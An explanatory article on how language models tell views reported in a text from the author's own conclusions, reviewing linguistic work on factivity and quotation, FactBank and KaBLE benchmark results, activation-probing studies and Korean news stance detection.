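# How language models tell reported views from endorsed conclusions

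## What is the difference between reporting a view and endorsing it?

A reported view is a claim that a text attributes to someone without the author vouching for it. An endorsed conclusion is a claim that the author, or the body that issued the text, puts forward as its own. Many documents contain claims that their authors do not hold. For example, a court publishes the opinions of judges who were outvoted, and a philosopher may give a theory its most persuasive form before rejecting it. Language models process both kinds of claim when they summarise an article or answer questions about a report. If a model confuses the two, its answer may attribute to an author a claim that the author was refuting.

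Here is an invented eight-sentence newspaper essay, with the source of each claim and the author's commitment to it. Commitment means whether the author presents the claim as true, false or undecided, and how strongly.

| | Sentence | Source of the claim | Author's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council closed Mill Street to cars in March. | The author | Certain |
| 2 | "The closure has killed trade here," said Dana Orr, who runs the hardware shop. | Orr (quoted opponent) | Certain that Orr said it; none to what she said |
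| 3 | She said the council had promised her a review by June. | The council, according to Orr | Certain that Orr said it; none to the promise |
| 4 | The best case for reopening the street goes like this: builders need to park at the door, and passers-by will never replace them. | An unnamed advocate (steelman) | None to the argument |
| 5 | Orr's own sales did fall in the spring. | The author, agreeing with Orr (concession) | Certain |
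| 6 | But she forgets that repairs shut the main road into town in the same months. | The author (rebuttal) | Certain |
| 7 | Trade on the rest of the street probably rose. | The author (rebuttal) | Probable |
| 8 | The council should keep the street closed to cars. | The author (conclusion) | Full |

Sentence 4 is a steelman, the strongest version of a position, stated by someone who need not hold it. Its second half has no quotation marks and no "she said". Only the opening phrase shows that the author is speaking for the other side, and a reader who saw only the part about passers-by would take it for the author's own opinion. No sentence states outright that Orr is wrong about trade, but sentence 7 implies it, so the author's position on her claim moves from undecided to "probably false" during the essay.

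### Three questions about one claim

Orr claims that the closure killed trade, and the essay's author concludes that this is probably false. The essay doesn't settle whether readers should believe Orr. Its author gives no sales figures, while Orr sees the street every day but has a stake in the outcome. If the council published accounts next month showing that takings had halved in every shop, readers should side with Orr. The labels in the table would stay the same, because the essay would still attribute the claim to Orr and conclude that it is probably false.

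Linguists have kept these matters apart for some time. In *Veridicity*, Karttunen and Zaenen (2005) distinguish whether an event in a text really occurred, who the source is, what stance the author takes, and whether the author indicates belief in the source. Saurí and Pustejovsky note in *Are You Sure That This Happened?* that wording reveals what authors want readers to think, which may differ from what they privately believe. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) treat the way a speaker presents a claim as a guide to what fact-checkers need to check, and leave the check itself as a separate, later step.

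Ordinary readers often treat an event as certain even when the writer only reports what someone else said about it. *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) describes a survey in which ten people read each of 642 sentences from FactBank and judged whether an event in the sentence did or would happen. FactBank is a collection of news text in which linguists had labelled how committed each source was to the events described. At least six of the ten readers agreed on 500 of the sentences. The linguists had marked the author as uncommitted in 156 of those, often because the sentence only relayed what somebody said. Most readers took the event as certain in 94 of the 156, and most answered that its status was unknown in only 21.

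If the *New York Times* printed that a company said its chairman had resigned, readers would infer that he had resigned. De Marneffe and colleagues argue that the author intends this inference and that "the company said" merely names the evidence. If so, some reporting is implicit endorsement. The survey supports this only indirectly, since it asked people what they thought had happened, not what the journalist had vouched for. But it does show why "the author did not commit to it" and "readers will not believe it" are different claims.

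A report can also influence a reader who doesn't accept the claim it reports. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes between whether a claim follows from a report of it and how much the report changes the probability of some other hypothesis. After reading Orr's remark, a model might answer "unknown" when asked whether the closure killed trade, but still think a shop on Mill Street is more likely to go out of business than it did before.

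### How wording shows who stands behind a claim

Direct quotation, as in sentence 2, reports a speaker's exact words, while indirect quotation, as in sentence 3, reports only their content. Newspapers often mix the two (*Orr said the closure had "killed trade"*), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) treats the words inside such marks as reporting both wording and content. Quotation marks are an unreliable sign of quotation, because speech has no obvious equivalent and writers also put them around words they want to distance themselves from, as in a "debate" that was really a fistfight. Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Quotation for Dummies*, discusses a BBC headline, "'Human foot' in Gateshead field turns out to be potato". The headline did not commit its editors to there having been a foot. On his analysis, the quoted words contribute only that somebody had called the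 object a human foot.

Where there are no marks, readers rely heavily on the reporting verb to tell whether the author endorses a view. Saurí and Pustejovsky describe each verb by two values, one for the source it introduces and one for the author. For Orr and the claim that trade fell, the values are as follows.

| Verb in "Orr … that trade fell" | Orr's position | Author's position |
|---|---|---|
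| says | True | Uncommitted |
| knows | True | True |
| denies | False | Uncommitted |
| supposes | Probably true | Uncommitted |
| forgets | Uncommitted | True |
| pretends | True, as she presents it | False |

"Forgets" explains the label on sentence 6. Orr is the grammatical subject, but the author vouches for the road repairs. Negation shows another difference between the verbs. "Orr does not know that trade fell" still commits the author to the fall, whereas "Orr did not say that trade fell" commits neither Orr nor the author to it. Falk and Martin (2017) point out in *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* that a small grammatical change can reverse the result with "remember". "She did not remember *to* lock the door" implies that she left it unlocked, but "She did not remember *that* she had locked the door" implies that she had locked it.

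These values are tendencies more than rules. In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser ran six experiments on 20 verbs and similar expressions. They found little support for a clean line between those that commit the speaker to the truth of what follows, such as "know", and those that do not, such as "think". One example they discuss begins "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers" and goes on to say that two doctors later proved otherwise. So "knows" is good evidence of endorsement but not proof. "Thinks" is not perfectly neutral, as it may hint that the belief is false. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 models with publicly downloadable parameters, found that both models and people leaned towards attributing a false belief to a character when the text used "thinks".

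Hedges, words that weaken a claim, come in two sorts that are easy to mix up. "Probably" lowers the author's own certainty, as in sentence 7. "Reportedly" attributes the claim to an unnamed source, so Saurí and Pustejovsky class it as leaving the author uncommitted. A hedge's effect also depends on the verb that introduces it. If Koenig *suspects* that Freidin may have left, Koenig considers the departure possible, but if Koenig *denies* that Freidin may have left, Koenig is certain that Freidin did not leave. Speakers can also avoid commitment by not saying who acted, and Goldin and colleagues marked such omissions, among other features, in nearly 5,000 sentences from Israel's parliament.

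Sentence 3 nests one source inside another, because the writer says that Orr says that the council made a promise. Any source the writer introduces is a nested source. Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie (2004), in *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language*, represent nested sources as chains that always begin with the writer, because readers learn what the other sources say or think only through the writer. When an article states that Sue thinks an election was fair, readers have only the writer's word for what Sue thinks.

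Each source in a chain of reports can hold a different position. Saurí and Pustejovsky give the example of a speaker, Nelles, who said that Germany had long been pretending that nuclear power is safe. As Nelles portrays it, Germany treats the safety of nuclear power as a fact. Nelles considers it false, and the writer who reports this takes no side. To analyse such a sentence, a program has to find the nested source, link it to the right claims and then label the source's belief in each, the three steps set out in *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025). If the program gets any step wrong, it attributes an opinion to someone who did not express it.

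### Use and mention

Philosophers draw a related distinction between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Reported speech counts as mention. In *Dan said "Bananas"*, the writer describes what Dan said. These examples come from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which studies posts that repeat hateful or false claims to oppose them. The exact boundary between use and mention is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several attempts to define it and describes problems with each.

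Mention and lack of endorsement often go together, but they are not the same thing, as Gligorić and colleagues note. In sentence 4 of the Mill Street essay, the writer uses the words of the steelman without asserting its argument. The question "Has the closure killed trade?" also uses words without committing anyone to the claim. A writer can also quote a claim and agree with it, as in *Orr put it best: "The closure has killed trade"*.

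Confusing mention with assertion can distort a measurement. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) studied teams of three AI agents planning a trip, in which the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A separate model judged the outputs and flagged any statement that conflicted with the true facts. The average error score across the judged outputs was 0.289 when the agents exchanged no messages and 0.554 when every agent received its teammates' outputs. The increase made it look as if one agent's error had spread to the others.

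But a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has made no error, and the judge's instructions counted that sentence as one. Rodrigues put the problem as a sum:

*rate of mentioned errors = rate of asserted errors + rate of attributed errors*

Sharing messages gives agents more of each other's claims to discuss, so the last term goes up even if no agent adopts a wrong value. To separate the terms, three judges from different companies labelled every fact in 1,832 saved outputs as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. Sharing messages raised the error rate by 0.20 when mentions of wrong values counted as errors, but changed it by −0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when only assertions counted. Of 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or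 source and one gave the right destination.

Rodrigues withdrew an earlier claim, based on similar runs, that sharing messages spreads errors. The correction has limits. No human had yet checked the new labels, a few combinations of agents and judges still showed a small rise in asserted errors, and the agents were instructed to flag discrepancies, which encourages this kind of reporting. Even so, most of the apparently large effect came from the scoring rule.

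### Whose word counts in which genre

Verbs and quotation marks show who holds a claim, but which claim counts as the document's position depends on the kind of document. An essay is the simple case, because only its author's view counts. Even if the Mill Street author had spent seven sentences on Orr's side, the author's own view in the eighth would still be the essay's position.

A judge who dissents from a court's decision fully endorses the conclusion of the dissent, but the majority makes the law. When a judgment contains several opinions, a reader therefore needs to identify what the court decided, rather than what the author of any one opinion concluded. The answer may depend on a line at the top of each opinion that records which judges joined it.

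A debate transcript may have no authoritative voice. In the parliamentary proceedings that Goldin and colleagues annotated, claims belong to the members who make them. A final vote decides what the parliament does but doesn't establish which speaker was right, so a model that summarises "the document's view" of such a debate has made one up. Reference works can be similar, as when the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents five theories of quotation with their strengths and weaknesses. Even a person whose own words state a view may only be describing it. The encyclopedia quotes passages from the philosophers Quine and Tarski when presenting one of the theories, but warns that it isn't attributing the theory to either man, since scholars disagree about whether they held it.

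### Reading a text and training on it

A model can encounter the Mill Street essay in a prompt or during training. If a user pastes the essay into the prompt, the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, don't change. The words "said Dana Orr" remain available while the model composes its answer, and anyone can check that answer against the essay. Training does change the parameters. In its basic form, the procedure goes through the essay word by word and adjusts them to make each next word more probable, treating Orr's sentence the same way as the author's. Afterwards the model normally has no copy of the essay to consult. It may have become more likely to state that the closure killed trade, to state that Orr said so, or simply to write like a local newspaper. The procedure has no separate step that records who made the claim.

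## How well do models identify who believes what in a sentence?

A model given the Mill Street essay has all the words it needs to work out that Orr, not the author, thinks the closure killed trade. The most detailed test of whether models use such words comes from FactBank, the news text that linguists labelled for commitment. Models from 2024 and early 2025 identified the authors' positions in it fairly well, but they did very badly on the positions of the people quoted, partly because of the marking rules.

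### Events, sources and labels

Murzaku and Rambow illustrate the task with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." A system first has to find the events, which in FactBank can be verbs, nouns such as "acquisition" and some adjectives. This sentence has two, "said" and "phasing". The system then finds the sources. The author always counts as one, and the verb "said" introduces another, Trurit Inc. Finally, the system labels each event true, false, probably true, probably false or unknown from the point of view of each source who takes a position on it, which should produce three labels for this sentence.

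| Source | Event | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Author | said | True |
| Author | phasing | Unknown |
| Trurit Inc. | phasing | True |

A line counts as correct only if its source, event and label all match the linguists' answer. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's lines that are correct with the share of the linguists' lines that it found. Suppose a system gets the first two lines right but writes "Trurit" in the third, where FactBank's conventions call for the single word "Inc." Its F1 is 67 overall, 100 for the author's beliefs and 0 for nested sources. A system that didn't recognise "phasing" as an event would also get 0 for nested sources, even though it hadn't confused one source with another.

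### Seven models on FactBank

Murzaku and Rambow ran seven models on FactBank's test set of 280 sentences, without training any of them for the task. They tried two designs. In the first, the model did every step from a single prompt that explained them all. In the second, which they call hybrid, a much smaller model named DeBERTa marked the events, and the large model found the sources and chose the labels.

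| Model | Overall F1, single prompt | Overall F1, hybrid | Author's beliefs, hybrid | Nested sources, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.1 | 72.0 | 77.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 21.4 |
| o1 | 65.0 | 70.3 | 78.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 22.9 |
| o3-mini | 62.4 | 65.5 | 75.2 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 65.3 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.1 | 58.8 | 66.0 | 19.9 |

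The best earlier system was a Flan-T5 model that Murzaku and Rambow had finetuned, or trained further, on labelled examples from FactBank. It scored 69.5 overall and 76.6 on the author's beliefs. No model beat either score with a single prompt. In the hybrid design, R1 beat the overall score by 2.5 points and o1 beat the author score by 2.3. These are narrow margins from single runs, and the hybrid systems also benefited from training, because DeBERTa had learned from FactBank's labels what counts as an event in that dataset. DeBERTa scored 89.0 at finding events, compared with 83.3 for the best of three large models.

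Finding events mattered even more in Italian. On ModaFact, a corpus that records only the author's beliefs, R1 scored 38.6 with a single prompt and 63.6 when another model supplied the events, close to the 64.4 of the best finetuned system. R1's low score with a single prompt therefore came mostly from failing to identify events as the corpus defines them, rather than from misjudging the authors' beliefs.

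### Why the nested score is so low

R1 had the best nested score of the seven, 25.3. Murzaku and Rambow sorted its 326 errors on nested sources into four kinds. The most common was a mismatch in the source, with 123 errors. R1 also missed an event 77 times. The other 126 errors were wrong labels and words that R1 wrongly treated as events. One of these kinds had 73 errors and the other 53, but the paper's main text and appendix disagree about which is which. Missed events and words wrongly treated as events therefore account for either 130 or 150 of the errors, and these have little to do with attribution.

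Even the source mismatches are not all the same kind of error. Murzaku and Rambow describe the most common kind as naming the author when the correct answer was a nested source, which confuses a reported view with the author's own. However, the appendix heading for those 50 cases seems to say that the author was the correct answer. In another 13 cases, FactBank's answer was the pronoun "it" and R1 tended to name the thing "it" referred to, which is hardly a misunderstanding.

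To reduce such penalties, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the models' source names in FactBank's style. Without this step, R1's nested score was 17.5. The score was 27.1 when GPT-4o could also see the correct names and decide whether the models' names matched them, so naming conventions explain little of the remaining error.

Some of the models' errors are also debatable. FactBank labels a future event unknown even for the person who predicts it. If a model reads "Mary said it will happen" and marks the event true for Mary, the answer is scored as wrong, though it is easy to defend.

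For these reasons, the score of 25.3 doesn't measure attribution alone, and it probably understates how well the models attributed beliefs. But marking rules are unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Giving the models a list of events raised their overall scores by 5.7 points on average and their nested scores by only 2.0. A run that gave them both the correct events and the correct source names would isolate attribution, but Murzaku and Rambow don't report one.

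### Older systems and the author's own beliefs

The higher scores for authors' beliefs may overstate what models can do. Early programs for this task relied on hand-written rules about particular verbs, and later ones learned from labelled sentences. In *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021), Jiang and de Marneffe tested BERT, an early language model, on several English collections. It scored well, but they concluded that a robust system was still far off, because BERT failed where the answer depended on context and implication. Most readers would gather from the paper's title that the writer doesn't think he knows better than the doctors, but this is only implied. A program that has learned only that "thinks" doesn't commit the author either way would miss it.

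Most work of that period dealt with the author alone. Murzaku, Osborne and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generative Event Factuality Prediction*, ran the first experiments on all of FactBank's sources and events. Gupta, Blodgett and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Political Rhetoric with Epistemic Stance Detection*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to label what the author and each person mentioned in a text assert, deny or leave open. Their simple model beat more elaborate ones. They then ran it over a large collection of American political opinion books to see whom authors on the left and right cite as respected allies or as bogeymen. Individual mistakes matter less in a tally across many books than in a summary of one article. The method also labels each clause separately, so it doesn't give the position of a whole book or article.

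### Evidence from 2026 models

Newer models have replaced all seven in the FactBank comparison, and the evidence on these newer models comes from related tasks. Rodrigues used three models as judges to sort agents' statements into asserted and attributed ones. He reports that the judges agreed well on which wrong values an agent had asserted, with a score of 0.763 over 10,992 labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judges also counted more asserted errors when errors were planted in the agents' instructions. These results suggest that recent models can often separate assertion from report when a prompt defines the two and names the facts to look for. They are weaker evidence than a FactBank score, since models can agree with each other and still be wrong.

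*Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models with people more directly. The test includes several kinds of question that need the same reasoning, such as what a given person believes and which people could answer a certain question. Its strict score gives credit only for getting every version right. GPT-4 had the best strict score in 2023, at 12.3. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60, while people scored 87.5. People did about equally well on every kind of question, but the models did worse when they had to list everyone who knew something than when they had to choose one person's belief from two options. FactBank also requires a full list, so models may have the same difficulty with it.

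### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from true and false statements. Some tasks ask whether a statement is true. Others state a belief and then ask about it, as in "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The model doesn't have to search for anything, and the answer is always yes, whether X is true or false. Parallel questions ask about the beliefs of a third person, such as Mary.

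The first version of the study tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. On questions about false beliefs, the models answered correctly 80.7% of the time when the belief was someone else's and 54.4% when it was the user's. The journal version tested 24 models, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the results by age of model.

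| | Models before GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop for false beliefs compared with true ones, "I believe" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop for false beliefs compared with true ones, "Mary believes" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were more accurate on facts and rarely failed to recognize that a third person, such as Mary, held a false belief, but they had hardly improved at recognizing when the user held one. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they correctly confirmed that someone held a false belief in 95% of third-person cases and 62.6% of first-person cases.

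Press coverage presented this as a general inability to tell belief from fact. The Mary questions matter more for reading documents, because anyone a journalist quotes, including Orr, is a third person. The newer models did well on those questions. That result is compatible with the poor nested scores on FactBank, because each KaBLE question is about a believer and a claim given in one short sentence, whereas FactBank requires the model to find every such pair in real news prose, where the believer may be a pronoun and the claim a noun.

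### Correcting a belief and misreporting it

James Zou, one of the KaBLE researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what percentage they believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't acknowledge that the user believes it.

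ChatGPT corrects the user's belief about brains without saying what the user believes. If it had replied "You believe that people use their whole brain", it would have misreported that belief. These two errors look the same in a multiple-choice test, because both can lead to the answer "No", but they do different kinds of harm. If a model summarising the Mill Street essay adds that Orr is wrong about trade, readers still learn what she thinks, but if it writes that she is pleased with trade, they can't recover her view from the summary.

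Most KaBLE errors on first-person beliefs seem to happen because the model corrects the claim instead of identifying what the speaker believes. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person task on ten open-weight models with 18 ways of stating a belief. They had another model sort a sample of the written reasoning by its main strategy. In 42.9% of the sample, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

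That comparison can't show what caused the errors, since a prompt that provokes fact-checking might be harder in other ways. So Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", the models correctly confirmed that someone held a false belief 48.3% of the time by default. This fell to 37.2% when they were told to check the facts and rose to 80.7% when they were told not to. The models could evidently do the task much better than they did by default, and had often been judging whether the belief was true instead of whether someone held it. Nearly a fifth of the answers were still wrong when the models were told not to check, so fact-checking doesn't explain all the errors.

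The gap in accuracy between true and false claims depended heavily on wording. The models did 28 points worse on false claims with "I believe", the only verb in the original task, and 50 points worse with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points better with "I seriously doubt". This reversal makes sense if they were checking facts, because someone who doubts a false claim is right and needs no correction. Five larger models did well when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident, but at 100% their accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points.

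A person who states a medical myth may well need to be corrected, and Nguyen and Salim point out that their instruction could also suppress legitimate corrections. Correction becomes a problem when the task is to record what somebody thinks, as in taking notes or reporting an interview. Nguyen and Salim tested only single exchanges with open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, so their results don't cover the strongest commercial systems.

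### Do models store a speaker's belief separately from the truth?

When a model corrects a user, its behaviour alone can't show whether it lost track of the user's belief or kept track of it and answered something else. Researchers therefore look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to use those numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true.

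*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on two models of 7 billion parameters, using stories in which a character may be mistaken. The probes could read both what the character believed, even when it was wrong, and what an all-knowing observer would believe, but they read the observer's belief more clearly.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how a model chooses between what someone believes and what is true. The researchers used short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with blue and "In fact the cup is" with red. The researchers looked for a small part of the activations that they could copy from one text to another to change the answer. The part they found held the colour but did not separate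 belief from reality. Swapping it changed both answers almost equally well, whether they had identified it through questions about Anna or about the real cup.

The separation appeared at the end of the question, where Steele and colleagues found another part of the activations that selected whose colour the model would give. They copied this part from a text about a different object in a different colour into a question that the model would otherwise have answered with the true colour. The answer changed to the believed colour in every case, never to the colour from the other text. Removing this part from OLMo-2-7B's activations cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%. Removing the matching part for reality cut accuracy on factual questions from 100% to 2%.

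These models therefore represent Anna's belief and the fact in the same format, and select one when they reach the question. When the question was just "The cup is", they usually gave the true colour. This is consistent with Nguyen and Salim's finding that instructions about how to answer can recover a belief that a model would otherwise override, though neither experiment tested the link directly.

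The same study also tested beliefs that a model had to infer. For example, if Carol saw Anna paint a cup blue but didn't see Ben repaint it red, Carol should think it is blue. Changing which painter she saw changed a 7-billion-parameter model's answer in 99% of cases. Models of 3 billion parameters couldn't do this task reliably. The experiments that altered activations covered only models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the texts were templates about colours and materials that stated outright what was true. The Trurit sentence doesn't state this, and its correct label for the author is "unknown", which this experiment didn't test.

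Another difficulty with probes is that they can detect information the model doesn't use to answer. Steele and colleagues found that, in one model, a probe could tell perfectly whether a colour word came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality, even though the component that supplied the colour did not use this difference.

Some evidence suggests that models also distinguish what people commonly believed from what is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people of a past era believed with false statements they did not believe. The pattern of activations separating these two groups was almost unrelated to the pattern separating true statements from false ones. According to the study, however, its truth probe might partly track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza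 and Søgaard (2026) are more confident that such patterns amount to something like belief. In their tests, large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did, though consistency was only moderate.

What a model treats as true may change after someone else speaks. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B, then applied the same probe after the user spoke again. The probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The paper also cites an experiment in which two models worked on a task together, and one model's assertion could shift the other's internal representation of whether the claim was true.

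## Do models find an article's own position by where things stand in it?

Knowing who holds each claim in the Mill Street essay isn't enough to identify the essay's own position. Four of its eight sentences present Dana Orr's side or concede something to it, and only three go against her, so a model that counted claims would pick the wrong side. A quicker method is to look where writers tend to put their own view, such as the headline or the first or last paragraph. This works fairly well in Korean news, but it should work badly on a text that opens with a view the writer later rejects.

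### Where Korean articles show their stance

In *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) assembled K-NEWS-STANCE, a collection of 2,000 Korean articles on 47 national issues. They left out straight news reports and kept analysis and opinion pieces, which are more likely to take a side. Two trained annotators marked whether each article supported, opposed or was neutral towards the issue it covered. They also marked 21,650 segments in the same way: headlines, first paragraphs (leads), final paragraphs (conclusions) and direct quotations. The average article had nearly eight quotations.

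One of the articles covers a law banning the dog meat trade. Its headline and lead describe animal rights groups welcoming the law, and the annotators marked both as supportive. The ending, which they marked as neutral, mentions the dog meat association's earlier threat to release two million dogs in Seoul. They marked the whole article as supportive, so its opening indicated its position better than its ending did.

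To measure how closely each part's stance goes with that of the whole article, Lee and colleagues used Cramér's V. It is 0 when two sets of labels are unrelated and 1 when knowing one label is enough to know the other. For labels with three possible values, the formula is

*V = √(χ² / 2n)*

where *n* is the number of pairs of labels and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the observed combinations depart from those that chance would produce. V was about 0.7 for headlines, leads and conclusions, and about 0.3 for quotations. These are not percentages of matching labels. V also ignores direction, so it would be 1 if quotations always took the opposite side from their article.

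Quotations are probably a weak guide to an article's own position because journalists quote people on both sides, and one person can argue both ways. For example, an article about a plan to move the gender equality ministry into the health and welfare ministry quotes a professor of public administration. He says that separating family policy from welfare had fragmented it, which counts as support for the plan, but he also says that a committee able to evaluate every ministry would be ideal, which counts as opposition.

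The role of a quoted opinion in an article also depends on the words around it. In *Detecting Stance in Media On Global Warming*, Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020) studied how 56,000 news articles framed opinions about climate change. An activist might write that "leading scientists agree" that warming is serious, while a sceptic could attribute the same claim to "mistaken scientists". Outlets on both sides used similar wording to affirm their own views and cast doubt on their opponents', though sceptical outlets cast doubt more often. Writers also often attributed their own view to a known public opponent of it, which made that person look like a hypocrite. A program that assumed writers quote opponents only to refute them would misread such a passage, because the writer agrees with the view attributed to the opponent.

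Leads are a better guide than quotations to an article's position, but an incomplete one. The annotators marked 52.7% of leads as neutral but only 33.7% of articles, so at least 19% of the articles took a side despite a neutral lead. The 0.7 figure may also be somewhat high, because the same two people marked both the articles and their parts, and their impression of an article could have affected how they read its first paragraph.

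Stance in this dataset also covers more than endorsement. Lee and colleagues' instructions to the models define a supportive article partly as one that emphasises supportive quotations. One article marked as opposed to the dog meat ban ends with a vendor's complaint that the business can barely cover its rent. Under this definition, an article can count as opposing a law even if its author never says the law is wrong.

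### Labelling the parts before judging the whole

Lee and colleagues used the segments to build JoA-ICL (Journalism-guided Agentic In-Context Learning), which works in three steps:

1. A small model, RoBERTa, reads each headline, lead, conclusion and quotation on its own, together with the name of the issue, and labels its stance.
2. The method writes these labels into the article as tags, so that a lead might begin with a tag marking it as oppositional.
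3. A large language model reads the tagged article and decides on the overall stance.

The researchers trained RoBERTa on the annotators' labels for 999 articles and used the other 1,001, which covered different issues, as the test set. They gave each large model four prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, one with six worked examples, and one with both additions. To measure the benefit of better labels, they also ran the method with the annotators' own labels in place of RoBERTa's. The table gives each model's best accuracy across the four prompts, in percent. Guessing would score about 33%.

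| Model | No segment labels | RoBERTa's labels | Annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.7 | 60.7 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.8 | 63.9 | 81.5 |
| EXAONE (2.4 billion parameters, finetuned) | 55.4 | 60.1 | 83.7 |

The annotators' labels raised accuracy by 12 to 28 points. That is an upper limit on what the method could gain, but it is little evidence of how well the models read, because correct labels for the headline, lead and conclusion reveal much of the answer. RoBERTa's labels raised the best scores by only 1 to 7 points. Lee and colleagues call this improvement consistent, but when the prompt stayed the same, adding RoBERTa's labels lowered accuracy in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did worse with the labels unless they also had worked examples.

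A more accurate labeller didn't help more. Given six examples, Gemini labelled 67.1% of segments correctly, compared with 59.2% for RoBERTa. But Gemini's accuracy on whole articles peaked at 63.0% with its own labels and 67.8% with RoBERTa's. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because RoBERTa was better at recognising neutral segments. If a labeller assigns a side to a neutral quotation, the large model receives false evidence about the article.

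Supportive articles were the hardest to classify. Without segment labels, Gemini called 128 of the 323 neutral and 48 oppositional. Models often missed approval that the writer implied but never stated, as in an article that described the benefits of cutting the number of legislators to 250. Even with the annotators' labels, models still sometimes misjudged an article as a whole when its quotations conflicted.

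The method also raised accuracy on CheeSE, a collection of German news articles labelled for stance, from 54.9% to 59.3% for GPT-4o-mini, from 56.6% to 61.4% for Gemini and from 48.7% to 59.0% for Claude. CheeSE has no labels for segments, so the researchers trained RoBERTa by giving every segment its article's label. A quotation from an opponent in a supportive article was therefore labelled supportive. RoBERTa could learn from these labels to guess an article's stance from a segment, but not to identify what individual speakers thought. The German result suggests that such guesses help a large model, but not that the method separates quoted views from the article's own.

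### Which labels mattered

Lee and colleagues then removed the labels one kind at a time, but the models could still read the lead and the quotations themselves. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best system of each type.

| Label removed | EXAONE with the annotators' labels | Gemini 2.0 Flash with RoBERTa's labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 67.8 |
| Headline | 82.7 | 67.2 |
| Lead | 76.3 | 61.0 |
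| Conclusion | 76.7 | 66.3 |
| Quotations | 82.8 | 67.6 |

Removing the lead's label hurt performance most in both systems. With the annotators' labels, removing the conclusion's label hurt almost as much, so it would be too simple to say that models rely on the lead. Removing the labels on quotations made little difference. Lee and colleagues suggest that the stance of a short quotation is hard to interpret, which could explain Gemini's result but not EXAONE's, because EXAONE had correct labels. A better explanation is that the stance of quotations is only weakly related to the article's own.

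Without the lead's label, Gemini scored 61.0%, lower than its 64.1% with the same prompt and no labels, so the remaining labels seem to have made it less accurate. The choice of segments also mattered somewhat. When the researchers instead labelled randomly chosen sentences of the same total length, Gemini scored 64.9% rather than 67.8%.

These results show that telling a model the stance of the lead helps it. They don't show whether a model gives the lead extra weight when nobody has tagged it, or what it would do if the same paragraph appeared further down. All four models are small or old by current standards, and stronger ones may depend less on such hints.

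### Texts that open with the other side

A news lead normally summarises the most important information, so it makes sense for a model to rely on it in news. In opinion pieces, the lead often sets a tone or provokes the reader instead. Removing the lead's label lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points on the 100 opinion pieces tested and by 6.5 points on the 901 analysis pieces. Removing the conclusion's label did not change accuracy on the opinion pieces, which is surprising if opinion writers tend to state their view at the end. But with only 100 opinion pieces, each point is a single article, so small differences here mean little.

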